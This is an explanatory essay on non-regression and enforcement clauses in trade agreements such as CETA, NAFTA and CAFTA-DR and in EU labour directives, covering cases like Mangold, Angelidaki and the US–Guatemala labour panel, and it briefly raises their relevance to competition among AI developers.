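# Non-Regression Clauses in Trade Agreements, and Whether They Fit Competition Between AI Developers

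## What is a non-regression clause, and what race is it meant to stop?

A non-regression clause is a promise not to reduce protection below an existing level. Governments put these clauses in trade and investment treaties, mostly to cover labour and environmental law. US agreements usually call them non-derogation clauses. Most apply only when a government weakens protection in a way related to trade or investment. They are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower protection to gain or keep an advantage, and all end up with less protection than they would have chosen together. Companies that develop AI may be similarly tempted to loosen their safeguards when a rival does, so the clauses are of some interest outside trade.

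An example with invented figures shows how the race works. Two neighbouring countries, A and B, both require factories to clean their waste water, and each has 10 points of welfare a year while both keep the rule. A country that drops the rule loses 4 points to dirty rivers and illness. If only one drops it, factories move there to save money, and the 7 points of welfare that their jobs and tax revenue provide move with them. If both drop it, the factories have no reason to move.

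| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 13 |
| A drops the rule | A 13, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

Cutting takes A from 10 to 13 if B keeps its rule, and from 3 to 6 if B has already cut, so A gains 3 points either way. B has the same incentive, so both cut and end up with 6, although both preferred 10. This can happen even if neither government wants dirty rivers. The result depends on the figures, though. If the factories carried only 2 points with them instead of 7, cutting alone would take A from 10 to 8, and A would have no reason to do it. How often real industries are mobile enough to start a race is a disputed empirical question.

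Suppose A and B now promise each other to keep their rules. The promise alone does not change the payoffs, since A can still get 13 by cutting its rules while B keeps its word. But it does give B grounds to respond, and A's expected loss from that response has to exceed the 3 points it gains by cutting. If B would notice a breach only half the time, a retaliatory tariff has to take more than 6 points from A. B could instead respond by dropping its own rules, which leaves A with 6 a year rather than 10. If B notices after one year, A has gained 3 points and then loses 4 every year, so it is worse off overall after one year of retaliation. If B takes five years to notice, A has gained 15 points, and it takes almost four years of retaliation to cancel them.

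B also has to know why A dropped its rule. A new industrial process may have made the old limits pointless, or a budget crisis may have left no money for inspectors. Countries would be reluctant to sign a promise that forbade every such change. Most treaties therefore include a trade link, under which weakening a rule breaches the clause only if it is meant to encourage trade or investment, or affects them.

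### One clause taken apart

Article 24.5 of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), which the EU and Canada signed in 2016, has three paragraphs in Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*. In the first, the parties recognise that it is inappropriate to encourage trade or investment by weakening the protection in their environmental law. In the second, they promise not to waive or otherwise derogate from that law, or offer to, in order to encourage trade or investment. In the third, they promise not to pursue the same aim through a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" that fails to enforce the law.

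The duty falls only on governments, so a factory that pollutes breaks its own country's law, not CETA. Chapter 1 of the agreement, as published by Global Affairs Canada, defines the parties as Canada on one side and, on the other, the EU, its member states or both, depending on which of them holds the relevant power. Each party must ensure that all levels of government observe the agreement, so a province that repeals a law could put Canada in breach.

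CETA sets no date for its baseline, the level used to measure any later weakening. Its references to laws include later amendments, so the baseline moves. If Canada tightens a limit in 2030, it may not then undercut the tighter limit for the sake of trade. The moving baseline is a problem when a parliament weakens a law, because the government can argue that it is fully complying with the law as amended.

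Whether that reply works depends on what counts as weakening. The words "waive or otherwise derogate" fit an exemption better than a repeal. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Interpretative Instrument on the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, which the parties agreed when they signed the treaty, largely addresses this by describing their commitment as one not to lower levels of environmental protection in order to encourage trade or investment. Two international lawyers, Mitchell and Munro (2023), also treat repeals and amendments as derogations when they discuss clauses of this type in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*. The government that brings a complaint does not have to show environmental damage, and an offer to waive the law is enough. CETA has no method for measuring overall protection when a government loosens one rule and tightens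 another. Mitchell and Munro list the difficulty of identifying and measuring a regression among the shortfalls of such clauses in general.

The trade link in Article 24.5 lies in the words "to encourage", which lawyers can read in more than one way. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, advises in *A Sustainability Toolkit for Trade Negotiators* that this wording covers only actions strategically intended to affect trade or investment. It prefers clauses that cover any weakening "in a manner affecting trade or investment", because a complainant then doesn't have to prove intent, which is difficult. Mitchell and Munro read "encourage" more broadly. They argue that for most investment clauses, the question is whether the weakening made the country a more competitive destination for capital, even if other things also attracted investors.

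Their examples show why the choice of test matters. When Ontario repealed its emissions trading law, the government said that it wanted to create jobs and let businesses grow, so the link to investment was plain. Spain cut its support for renewable energy to avoid defaulting on public debt. That may eventually have helped investment by improving public finances and steadying the economy, but each extra step makes it harder to argue that the cut was the means of encouraging investment. Spain would probably pass a strict test of motive but might fail a test of competitive conditions.

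CETA gives a government few defences once a complainant has made its case. The general exceptions in Chapter 28 of the Global Affairs Canada text, which cover measures such as those necessary to protect health, do not apply to the environment chapter, though the national security exception does. The environment chapter also recognises each party's right to set its own levels of protection and modify its laws, but only in a manner consistent with the agreement, including Article 24.5. Mitchell and Munro object that clauses of this kind contain no test of proportionality, so a government with a good reason for reducing protection cannot use that reason as a defence. In practice, it would have to argue that the reduction lacks the link to trade that the clause requires.

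CETA's remedy for a breach is mild. Under the environment chapter in the Global Affairs Canada text, a party first asks for consultations. If these fail, it may after 90 days request a panel of three independent experts, which delivers an interim report within 120 days of its formation and a final one within a further 60. The parties must publish the final report. If the panel finds a breach, they have three months to try to agree on a measure or an action plan, and a joint committee monitors what follows. The chapter allows no other procedure, so neither Canada nor the EU can respond to a proven breach with tariffs under it. To detect breaches, the treaty relies partly on the public, whose submissions each government must consider, and on advisory groups drawn from business and environmental organisations. In the A and B example, CETA makes B more likely to notice a breach and makes the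 breach embarrassing for A, but it sets no definite penalty to offset A's 3 points.

### Weakening, waiving and not enforcing

Treaties often include three separate promises because a government can lower protection without changing its laws. Country A's parliament might double the amount of waste that every factory may discharge. Its environment minister might instead keep the limit but exempt one car maker that is considering building a plant. Or the limit might stay in force for everybody while inspectors stop visiting. All three harm the rivers, but each requires different evidence from a complainant. The first requires a comparison of the old and new laws, the second a permit or a letter to the investor, and the third a record showing that inspections did not happen.

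Drafters do not always treat the three alike. The free trade agreement between Hong Kong and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), which IISD reproduces as a model, sets a different test for each. The parties may not weaken the level of protection in their laws with the "sole intention" of encouraging investment or gaining a competitive trade advantage. They may not waive or derogate from those laws "in order to" do so, a test that omits the word "sole". They also promise to enforce their environmental laws faithfully, and this duty has no link to trade. A government could therefore defend a general cut in protection by pointing to any second motive, but failing to enforce its laws would be a breach even without a commercial motive.

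CETA requires the same link to trade whether a party waives its law or fails to enforce it, but a failure to enforce must also be a sustained or recurring course of conduct, so a single missed inspection is not a breach. A promise to keep enforcing existing law is called an effective-enforcement clause. It usually appears alongside the non-regression clause, and a complainant who relies on the wrong one may lose a case that the facts would otherwise support.

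### From Mexico to more than 150 states

The first non-regression clause came out of a debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Canada, Mexico and the United States signed in 1992. During the negotiations, critics in the United States feared that factories would move to Mexico to take advantage of lax environmental standards and poor enforcement. As Mitchell and Munro (2019) explain in *No Retreat*, critics argued that the United States would lose plants and jobs, and that its strict rules would push production towards dirtier methods across the border. Goods made under weaker rules would also be cheaper, and American producers who had to compete with them would press for weaker rules at home. Some also speculated that Mexico would cut its standards further to attract investors.

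The administration of George H. W. Bush studied whether firms would relocate to avoid environmental costs, and concluded that they would do so only where those costs and existing trade barriers were both high, which was true of a handful of industries. It still proposed a strict clause in its draft of June 1992, under which no party "shall" eliminate, waive, reduce or otherwise derogate from environmental measures of general application as an inducement to investors. By the end of the talks, negotiators had changed "shall" to "should" and removed the express references to eliminating and reducing measures.

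The result was Article 1114(2) of *NAFTA*. It states that it is inappropriate to encourage investment by relaxing health, safety or environmental measures, and that a party should not waive or otherwise derogate from such measures to encourage investment. If a party thinks another has done so, its only remedy under the article is to request consultations, which the two must then hold "with a view to avoiding any such encouragement".

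The article had two weaknesses. It addressed only the fear that Mexico would cut its standards further, and did nothing to raise standards that were already low. It also gave governments little reason to fear cutting their rules. Geoff Garver, who ran the citizen complaints process at NAFTA's environmental commission from 2000 to 2007, wrote as the renegotiation of NAFTA approached that no country had ever used the article to challenge another's rollbacks. His *NAFTA Renegotiations Offer Chance to Fix its Mistakes* lists rollbacks in the United States and Canada that in his view ignored the article. Garver is a severe critic of the agreement, and nobody tested whether those rollbacks met the trade link, but governments cannot have worried much about a clause that went unused through more than two decades of rollbacks.

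NAFTA's article covered investment but not trade in goods. The United States and Jordan filled that gap in an agreement they signed in 2000. The US government's guide for exporters, *How U.S. Companies Can Benefit*, describes it as the first trade agreement with provisions on labour and the environment in its own text. Each country promised only to "strive to ensure" that it did not relax those laws to encourage trade with the other. But each promised outright to enforce its environmental laws effectively, and a persistent or repeated failure to do so would breach the agreement if it occurred "in a manner affecting trade" between the two. That phrase later became the central issue in a labour case against Guatemala. NAFTA had kept similar language in an environmental side agreement with its own dispute process, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Jordan Free Trade Agreement* singles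 out the move into the main text as a precedent.

The wording in American agreements then became stricter in stages. Mitchell and Munro trace the change from "should" in NAFTA to "shall strive" in the agreements of the early 2000s, then to "shall" after the Democrats won Congress in 2006 and struck a deal on trade policy with the Bush administration in 2007. The agreement that replaced NAFTA, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), has a "shall" clause covering trade and investment, and a party that wins a case may impose economic countermeasures.

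Other countries also adopted non-regression clauses, and not always under pressure from the United States or the European Union. Nigeria has one with Singapore, and Rwanda has one with the United Arab Emirates. Mitchell and Munro count 158 states that had accepted a non-regression clause on investment in at least one treaty by 2023, and 109 that had accepted one on trade. The World Trade Organization's agreements contain none, and neither does the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the large Asian trade pact of 2020. Some investment treaties let a foreign company sue the host state over a breach, although Mitchell and Munro knew of no claim that rested directly on a non-regression clause.

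### Fair competition or protection for its own sake

The United States and the EU have promoted these clauses for different reasons. The US aim has stayed close to the original fear about Mexico, that a trading partner might use weak environmental rules to gain an advantage. The EU began using similar clauses in the late 2000s and gave another reason. According to Mitchell and Munro, it uses its bargaining power in trade to promote sustainable development abroad. Accordingly, the aims that CETA's parties set out for the labour and environment chapters, in the Global Affairs Canada text, start with sustainable development. But in the Brexit talks, the EU worried that a large neighbour would undercut it, and argued much as the United States had.

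What a government objects to depends on its purpose. In the invented example, a government that wants fair competition objects to the 7 points of jobs and revenue that cross the border, while one that wants clean rivers objects to the 4 points of damage. If A drops its rule and no factory moves, B has no complaint about competition because it has lost nothing, but A's rivers are just as dirty.

CETA falls between the two. The EU and Canada state in their joint instrument that governments can remedy a violation regardless of whether it negatively affects an investment or an investor's expectations of profit. Mitchell and Munro take this to mean that the clause can apply even where no competitive disadvantage results. A narrower reading is possible, because Global Affairs Canada's text of the instrument uses almost the same words elsewhere to protect against investor complaints when governments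 change their laws. On either reading, Article 24.5 keeps its link to trade, so a cut made for purely domestic reasons falls outside the clause even if it does great environmental harm. That result makes more sense if the goal is fair competition than if it is environmental protection.

Anyone who drafts such a clause must therefore decide whether a complainant has to prove that protection fell, that the government lowered it to win trade or investment, that trade or investment actually shifted, or some combination of these.

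## How do EU directives stop governments from using them as a reason to cut worker protection?

The European Union puts non-regression clauses into its own labour laws as well as into treaties with other countries. Schmidt, in *The Principle of Non-discrimination in Respect of Age*, dates the first of these labour-law clauses to the end of the 1980s, so they are slightly older than the NAFTA article, the first such clause in a trade agreement. Under the labour-law clauses, a complainant has to link the weakening of worker protection to the EU law that contains the clause, rather than to trade.

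That law is usually a directive, which obliges member states to achieve a result by a deadline. Each state then passes its own legislation to do so, which lawyers call transposition. Labour directives have traditionally set a minimum and left states free to offer more. Suppose a directive guarantees four weeks' notice of dismissal and country A already guarantees eight. A doesn't need to change its notice period. But its parliament has to look at the subject anyway, and a government that has long wanted to please employers can cut the period to four weeks and tell the unions that the EU requires it.

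In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Tizzano delivered on 30 June 2005*, Antonio Tizzano (2005) complained that governments "all too often" blamed non-existent EU obligations for their own cuts to worker protection. He was an Advocate General, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice before they decide a case. Most labour directives now contain a clause against this practice, as Davies (2018) points out in *How has the Court of Justice changed its management and approach*.

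### Clause 8(3) and the falling age limit

Davies treats clause 8(3) of the Framework Agreement on fixed-term work as a typical non-regression clause. European federations of trade unions and employers concluded the agreement in March 1999, and a directive made it binding on member states that year. Under the clause, "implementation of this agreement shall not constitute valid grounds" for a state to reduce "the general level of protection afforded to workers in the field of the agreement". The baseline is the protection national law already gave, which may be far above the agreement's own minimum.

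A fixed-term contract ends on an agreed date or when a task is complete. Schmidt explains that it spares the employer the trouble and cost of a dismissal, and that German labour courts came to accept such contracts only for an objective reason, such as replacing an absent colleague. Legislation later created exceptions. Under a 1996 law, employers needed no reason if the worker was at least 60, and faced no limit on the contract's length or renewals. The law that transposed the directive lowered the age to 58 from January 2001, and the Hartz Law lowered it to 52 from January 2003 until the end of 2006.

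In June 2003 a lawyer named Rüdiger Helm hired Werner Mangold, who was 56, for eight months. Their contract gave the age rule as the only ground for the fixed term. Mangold sued a few weeks after starting work. The German government suspected that the two men had staged the dispute, because Helm had publicly attacked the rule. But the labour court in Munich accepted the dispute as genuine and asked the Court of Justice whether lowering the age limit breached clause 8(3).

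In *Werner Mangold v Rüdiger Helm* (2005), the Court of Justice began by holding that "implementation" covers every domestic measure intended to achieve a directive's objective, including later laws that add to or amend the original ones. Germany had argued that it meant only the original transposition, which would have excluded the Hartz Law. Under the Court's reading, a government cannot avoid the clause by transposing a directive faithfully and cutting protection two years later.

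This did not help Mangold, because the agreement does not prohibit a reduction that is "in no way connected" to its implementation. The Court found that Germany had lowered the age limit to encourage the employment of older people, not to implement the agreement, and so had not breached the clause.

Tizzano had set out the evidence for that motive. Germany had relaxed the rules for older workers before the directive existed, and the Hartz Law followed a government commission's finding that an unemployed person over 55 had about a one-in-four chance of finding work again. This is good evidence about the cut from 58 to 52, but weaker evidence about the cut from 60 to 58, which Germany made in the law that transposed the directive. The Court considered the cuts together, and relied on the Munich court's account and on what the German government said at the hearing.

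The Court still rejected the German rule, because it discriminated by age. A directive of 2000 allows governments to treat workers differently by age only if they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court accepted that helping unemployed older people into work was a legitimate aim. But the rule applied to everybody over 52, whether or not they had been unemployed, and employers could keep them on one fixed-term contract after another until they drew a pension. The Court held that this went further than necessary and told the national court to set the rule aside. Schmidt reports that the judgment was particularly controversial because Germany still had a year left to transpose the discrimination directive.

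The same motive thus succeeded under clause 8(3) but failed under discrimination law. To justify age discrimination, a government has to show that its measure suits the aim and goes no further than necessary, whereas clause 8(3) requires only a motive unconnected with the directive. The lack of a proportionality test helps governments here because they don't have to show that their reason is a good one. Under treaties such as CETA, the lack of such a test counts against them.

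### A link with the directive and a general reduction

The Court of Justice set out the conditions for a breach more fully in *Kiriaki Angelidaki and Others v Organismos Nomarchiakis Autodioikisis Rethymnis* (2009), which concerned the contracts of local government workers in Crete. According to the Greek court, a 1920 law turned a fixed-term contract into a permanent one if the job met a permanent need. A 2004 decree, which transposed the directive for the public sector, dropped this conversion except under restrictive transitional conditions. The decree also excluded workers on their first or only contract.

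In the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the Court refused to interpret clause 8(3) restrictively. It extended the clause to workers on a single contract, even though the agreement's rules against abuse cover only successive contracts. But it held that the clause prohibits a reduction in protection only if the reduction is connected with implementing the agreement and affects the general level of protection.

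Greece denied the connection. It said it wanted to preserve competitive recruitment to the civil service, and a 1994 law had already forbidden conversion for the contracts it covered. The Court still thought a connection was possible. According to the Greek court, the right to conversion was in force when the EU adopted the directive, and Greece amended its constitution to forbid conversion between the date the directive took effect and the deadline for transposing it. For workers on a single contract, the Court saw no sign in the file of any aim other than implementing the directive. It left the final finding to the Greek court, but it had evidently looked beyond the purpose the government gave in its pleadings.

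The condition about the general level of protection is harder for workers to meet. A reduction counts only if it is large enough to affect national law on fixed-term work as a whole. The Court thought that a cut confined to public-sector workers on a single fixed-term contract would not be enough unless they made up a significant proportion of the country's fixed-term workers, but it gave no figure. It also accepted that the decree's limits on successive contracts could make up for the lost right to conversion, if those limits were new to Greek law.

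In a country with a million fixed-term workers, a cut that takes a valuable right from 30,000 of them would probably pass this test. A cut that affects all of them might also pass if the same law gives them something in return. But a state implementing the agreement may not reduce protection below the agreement's own minimum.

Francesca Sorge complained about a smaller change. The Italian postal company hired her in 2004 to cover for absent delivery staff. A 1962 law had required such contracts to name the absent worker and give the reason for the replacement, which helped the new worker judge whether the reason was real. Italy repealed that rule in the decree that transposed the directive.

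In *Francesca Sorge v Poste Italiane SpA* (2010), the Court of Justice explained how the Italian court should decide whether a change in worker protection was linked to the directive. The change is linked if the legislature wanted a new balance between employers and workers in view of the directive's safeguards, but not if it stems from a "clearly identified different objective". For instance, the legislature might relieve employers of an old duty because they had acquired new ones, which would be a link. The Court saw no different objective in the papers before it.

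*Sorge* makes the government's position a little harder to defend than *Mangold* did, because a wish to compensate employers for the directive does not count as a separate purpose. Italy could still win by showing that the general level of protection had not fallen. The repeal affected only replacement staff, and the new decree required every fixed-term contract to state its reasons in writing, which the old law had not.

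The comparison also has to stay within one field of law. Davies cites the *Bulicke* case, in which Germany gave victims of age discrimination less time to sue than victims of sex discrimination already had. The Court found no regression, partly because it treated age and sex discrimination as different fields.

### What a national court can do

Even a worker who proves both conditions may get little from a court. If a provision of a directive is unconditional and sufficiently precise, it has direct effect, which means that an individual can rely on it against the state in a national court. In *Angelidaki*, the Court of Justice held that clause 8(3) does not have direct effect, because individuals cannot derive a clear right from a ban on lowering the general level of protection. A national court that finds a breach therefore cannot use the clause to disapply the offending law.

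A national court must interpret national law, as far as possible, to achieve the directive's aim. If a statute has two plausible meanings, the judge should choose the one that fits the directive better. But the judge may not contradict the statute. The Court of Justice added in *Sorge* that interpretation cannot make rules applicable that are no longer formally valid, so the Italian court could not use it to bring back the repealed law of 1962.

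A worker might instead sue the state for damages, a remedy the Court mentioned in *Angelidaki* for cases where interpretation cannot achieve the required result. Damages are available only if the directive was meant to give individuals rights and a court can identify the content of those rights. Clause 8(3) would probably fail that requirement for the same reason it lacks direct effect. The European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice without relying on direct effect, but workers cannot force it to act.

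Davies concludes that a breach of the clause seems unlikely, and that a worker who proved one might be unable to enforce the clause. Mangold had more success with discrimination law, which required the national court to set the age rule aside even in a dispute with a private employer.

### The escape, and the case for leaving it open

The clause's main weakness is that a government can easily give another reason for the cut. Governments that cut worker protection nearly always say they want to create jobs, save public money or simplify the law. A government that commissions a report beforehand and states its purpose in the bill will have the kind of evidence that satisfied the Court in *Mangold*. The clause mainly constrains governments that cite the directive as their reason, or that change the law while transposing it and record no other aim.

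On the Court's reasoning, a member state can also cut protection to compete with other countries without breaching a clause like 8(3), because that motive has nothing to do with implementing a directive. It could, for example, openly make dismissals easier to win a car plant from its neighbour. This is a little odd, because the directive grew partly out of a 1990 proposal about employment relationships that distort competition, as the Court recalled in *Angelidaki*. Under clauses between trading partners, by contrast, a government can avoid a breach if its reason is domestic, and a company under a similar ban might be able to do the same.

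Tizzano nevertheless made a serious case for reading the clause narrowly. He thought such provisions were binding, though some commentators regarded them as mere political exhortation. But he distinguished a "standstill" clause, which would forbid any reduction in protection, from a "transparency" clause, which forbids a government to pass off its own policy as an EU obligation. He read Clause 8(3) as a transparency clause, under which a state may cut protection for reasons other than the directive if it respects the directive's requirements and can show that those reasons exist.

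The argument for the narrow reading rests partly on the directive's wording, which bars governments from using the directive to justify a cut but does not bar the cut itself. It also rests on the EU treaties, which task the EU with supporting and complementing member states' social policy. A standstill would block cuts even where member states had good reason to make them. If the directive had frozen every national rule on fixed-term work, a parliament elected ten years later on a promise of labour reform could have added protection but never removed any. Governments might also hesitate to go above a minimum if they could never lower protection again. Under the narrow reading, voters can still choose whether to cut protection, and they know whom to hold responsible. That restrains a government only if voters notice the cut and object to it, and Tizzano gave no evidence about how often they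 do.

Davies adds that the directives on part-time, fixed-term and agency work protect people in those jobs but also, to differing degrees, promote such jobs. If the Court enforced non-regression strictly, critics could accuse it of protecting people in secure jobs at the expense of the unemployed and those in less secure work. The German age limit raised this problem directly, because it removed a protection in the hope of getting older people hired.

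### Minimum wages and platform work

Newer directives follow the model of clause 8(3). The Minimum Wage Directive of 2022 and the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through delivery and other apps, each have a general clause under which the directive is not a valid ground for reducing existing protection. Tizzano thought governments were most tempted to present a domestic cut as an EU obligation when they first transposed a directive. The Platform Work Directive has just reached that stage, as member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it.

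The Minimum Wage Directive also had a stricter rule, which the Court annulled in November 2025. Some countries adjust their minimum wage automatically in line with an index, such as a price index. Article 5(3) allowed this provided that the mechanism "does not lead to a decrease of the statutory minimum wage". Social Europe's *After landmark EU court judgement the EU Minimum Wages Directive is alive* calls this a non-regression clause, but unlike clause 8(3) it did not depend on the government's reasons. If a country tied an hourly minimum of €12 to a price index and the index fell by 1%, the formula would give €11.88, but the rule would have kept the minimum at €12.

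Denmark, with Sweden's support, had asked the Court to annul the whole directive because the EU treaties exclude pay from the EU's powers over social policy. An Advocate General agreed in January 2025, but the Court upheld most of the directive. According to its press release, *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), the exclusion covers only direct interference in setting pay. The Court found such interference in the list of criteria that governments had to consider when setting minimum wages and in the rule against decreases under automatic indexation.

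The formal ruling, in the Official Journal's *Kingdom of Denmark v European Parliament, Council of the European Union* (2026), removes the condition about decreases but keeps the permission to index minimum wages. It dismisses Denmark's other claims, so the directive's general non-regression clause remains in force. In the example, EU law now allows the minimum wage to fall to €11.88 but does not require it. National bans on such decreases still apply unless parliaments repeal them. The Commission stressed, in EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes the judgment of the EU Court largely confirming the validity* (2025), that the ruling does not affect the national laws that transpose the directive.

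Commentators disagree about how serious the loss is. Müller and Schulten, in *Minimum wages in Europe*, write that the Court upheld the directive with a few minor exceptions. *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of Social Constitutionalism* treats the end of the rule against decreases as the most alarming part of the judgment. It argues that the Court was inconsistent, because if the EU can permit indexation without interfering in pay, a small condition on indexation should not be interference either. But the Court's distinction seems defensible, since permitting indexation leaves the amount to the state, while the condition set a floor in euros at the existing wage.

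The article also argues that the annulment is especially worrying when inflation is high, but a minimum wage tied to prices rises with them, and the annulled rule would have mattered only when the index fell. The article wrongly claims that the Court never invoked the right to fair working conditions in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *CJEU Case C-19/23 / Judgment* (2025), from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), includes an extract on that right, in which the Court held that the Charter cannot extend the EU's powers.

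The practical loss is therefore probably small, but the annulled rule had closed the loophole left by *Mangold*, since governments could not justify a decrease by giving another reason. The Court's objection applied only to pay, so the EU might still be able to impose a similar rule on, for example, rest breaks, if enough member states were willing to give up the freedom that Tizzano defended.

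## What must be proved under US agreements, from Guatemala to the USMCA?

A government's reasons could decide the outcome under the EU's labour-law clauses, but they hardly mattered in the leading case under a US trade agreement. The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws and that the failure had affected trade. It proved the failure at eight workplaces but an effect on trade at only one, and it lost. Under the USMCA, a later agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a complainant largely does not have to prove an effect on trade.

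### A complaint about enforcement, not a change in the law

In 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation, and six Guatemalan unions complained to the US government about Guatemala's enforcement of its labour laws. They filed the complaint under the Dominican Republic–Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA-DR) of 2004. According to *Guatemala Submission under CAFTA-DR*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, the two governments held consultations in late 2010, and the United States asked for a panel of arbitrators in August 2011. This was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, according to the International Labor Rights Forum, a workers' rights group. The governments then paused the case to negotiate a plan for better enforcement. Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of the plan, and the United States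 restarted the case in September 2014. The panel issued its final report in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

A party breaches Article 16.2.1(a) of CAFTA-DR only if it fails to enforce its labour laws effectively "in a manner affecting trade between the Parties". The failure must also form a course of action or inaction that is sustained or keeps recurring. Because this is an effective-enforcement clause, the case against Guatemala did not require proof that it had changed its law.

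The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) explains that, under Guatemalan law, an employer could not dismiss anyone without a judge's permission once workers had filed a list of demands for collective bargaining. A judge who received a complaint about an unlawful dismissal had to order the worker's reinstatement within 24 hours. The United States complained that employers ignored these orders and the courts let them. CAFTA-DR requires parties to enforce their labour laws and also has a non-regression clause on labour, but a party can bring a case to a panel only over the enforcement duty.

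The ruling is still relevant to non-regression clauses because many of them contain the same phrase about affecting trade. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (Ortino, 2021) gives the EU's agreement with South Korea as an example.

### 74 workers at eight workplaces

The United States had to show that each of its factual claims was more likely true than not. It relied heavily on written statements by Guatemalan workers who feared reprisals, and its lawyers blacked out the names of workers, judges and inspectors. Guatemala objected that it could not check or answer evidence from people it could not identify. The panel admitted the statements but looked for other documents that supported them. The panel had few ways to find out more, because it could not order either government to hand over documents and the rules did not provide for witnesses at the hearing.

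The panel found that Guatemala's courts had failed to enforce orders for 74 workers whom employers had dismissed for trying to organise. They had worked for four companies that loaded ships, three clothing manufacturers and a rubber plantation. The delays ranged from about three and a half months to six years. A second US claim, about labour inspectors, mostly failed. The panel accepted only one instance, in which the inspectorate took no action after a clothing manufacturer had obstructed inspections.

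The panel thought it was a close question whether these failures amounted to a "course" of inaction. It saw similarities among them, and a wide gap between what the law required and what the courts did. But 74 workers at eight sites over about five years seemed to the panel a small number to infer a pattern from. It assumed in the United States' favour that there was a course, because the claim would fail anyway on the requirement of an effect on trade.

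CAFTA-DR also protects governments that use reasonable discretion in enforcement or decide in good faith to spend their resources elsewhere. Guatemala argued that the United States had to prove that no such justification applied. The panel disagreed and held that a government relying on a justification must prove it, though the complainant still had to prove the effect on trade.

### What counts as affecting trade

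Guatemala argued that the United States had to prove that the lack of enforcement had changed prices or trade flows, and that Guatemala had intended this. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel rejected both requirements. A company that saves on labour may keep the money as profit, so its prices need not fall. If they do fall, the cause might be the exchange rate or cheaper materials, and only the company has the figures needed to tell. Trade flows may not change either, because competitors in another country might cut their own wages to keep their market share. A race to the bottom would then be under way without showing up in the trade statistics. The panel also held that a failure to enforce can affect trade whether or not the government intends it to.

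The United States argued for a broad test, under which a failure to enforce labor laws affects trade if it alters the conditions of competition. It argued that any failure to enforce such laws does this automatically when the employer is engaged in trade, because it lowers the employer's costs. Under this test, the clause would exclude only failures with no connection to trade, such as failures to protect civil servants whose work produces nothing for export.

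The panel thought that this would make the words "affecting trade" meaningless. A failure can affect an employer who exports without affecting exports. If the countries had wanted to cover every failure in a traded sector, they could have used the looser term "trade-related", which was already in NAFTA's labour side agreement. The panel also pointed to CAFTA-DR's aim of promoting fair competition within the free trade area, which a failure with no effect on trade would hardly threaten. And some failures are too brief, too local or too small to help an employer compete.

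It settled on a test between the two. A failure affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. To apply the test, the panel asked three questions about each employer:

1. Did it export to another CAFTA-DR country in a competitive market, or compete with imports from one?
2. What effects did the failure to enforce the law have on it?
3. Were those effects large enough to give it some competitive advantage?

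On paper, the panel's test was not especially demanding. The employer did not have to be important in its industry, and the United States did not have to put an exact figure on the advantage. The panel was also willing to infer an advantage from the likely consequences of a failure.

### Where the shipping claim broke down

The four shipping companies loaded cargo at Port Quetzal on Guatemala's Pacific coast. The United States argued that weak enforcement lowered the companies' costs, which made Guatemalan exports cheaper to ship. It did not argue that the companies competed with those in foreign ports. Its argument therefore required the companies to pass their cost advantage on to their customers, and the panel broke it into four steps.

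| What the United States had to prove | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemalan exporters used the port to reach other CAFTA-DR countries | Five clothing producers sent goods worth $44 million to the United States through it between 2006 and 2014 | Proved |
| At least one of the four companies served such exporters | Two witnesses said that one of them, NEPORSA, loaded bananas for the United States; there was nothing on what the other three loaded | Some evidence, no final finding |
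| Weak enforcement cut that company's costs | It avoided the cost of complying with the court orders, and perhaps of dealing with a union | Some evidence, no final finding |
| Exporters received enough of the saving to gain an advantage | None on loading fees, or on how much loading mattered to exporters' costs | Not proved |

The United States treated the last step as automatic. In an ordinary market it might have been, because companies that compete for customers tend to pass on their savings. But these companies worked under contract to a quasi-governmental body that ran the port. No evidence showed that they competed with one another, so they might have kept the savings.

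Even if they had passed it on, the amount might have been trivial. Suppose, with invented figures, that loading makes up 1% of an exporter's costs and the fee falls by 5%. The exporter's total costs then fall by 0.05%, which is unlikely to win it many orders. The panel said it did not need precise figures, but it had not received even approximate ones. The United States might have been able to get some of this evidence. Guatemala suggested asking American companies that bought the goods, and an exporter would presumably know what it paid to load a ship.

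### One advantage, but no breach

The three clothing manufacturers, Avandia, Fribo and Alianza, were a simpler case because they were exporters themselves. US customs records showed that all three had sold goods worth millions of dollars to the United States. They had also avoided fines and back pay, but the United States did not estimate the amounts or compare them with each company's labour costs, so the CAFTA-DR arbitral panel could not say that these savings alone gave any of them an advantage.

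The other possible saving came from not having a union. In November 2006 Avandia dismissed nine workers, the entire provisional committee of a new union, who had tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered their reinstatement eight days later, but after nine months only two were back, in lesser jobs. No witness described the effect on the union, but the panel did not think one was needed. The dismissals had removed the union's leaders and served as a warning to everyone else, and the court's inaction showed the company that it could do the same again. The panel concluded that this had necessarily given Avandia some competitive advantage, because for a substantial period it removed the risk that its workers would organise.

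The panel did not make the same inference about Fribo. That company took back 15 dismissed workers about three months after a court order and closed soon afterwards. No evidence showed that any of the 15 had led the union, and no worker or organiser explained how the delay had affected it. At Alianza, the evidence proved only one unlawful dismissal, although the United States had alleged 32 more. At Solesa, the rubber plantation, the evidence proved two unlawful dismissals, but the only evidence that the company exported was a worker's unsupported statement.

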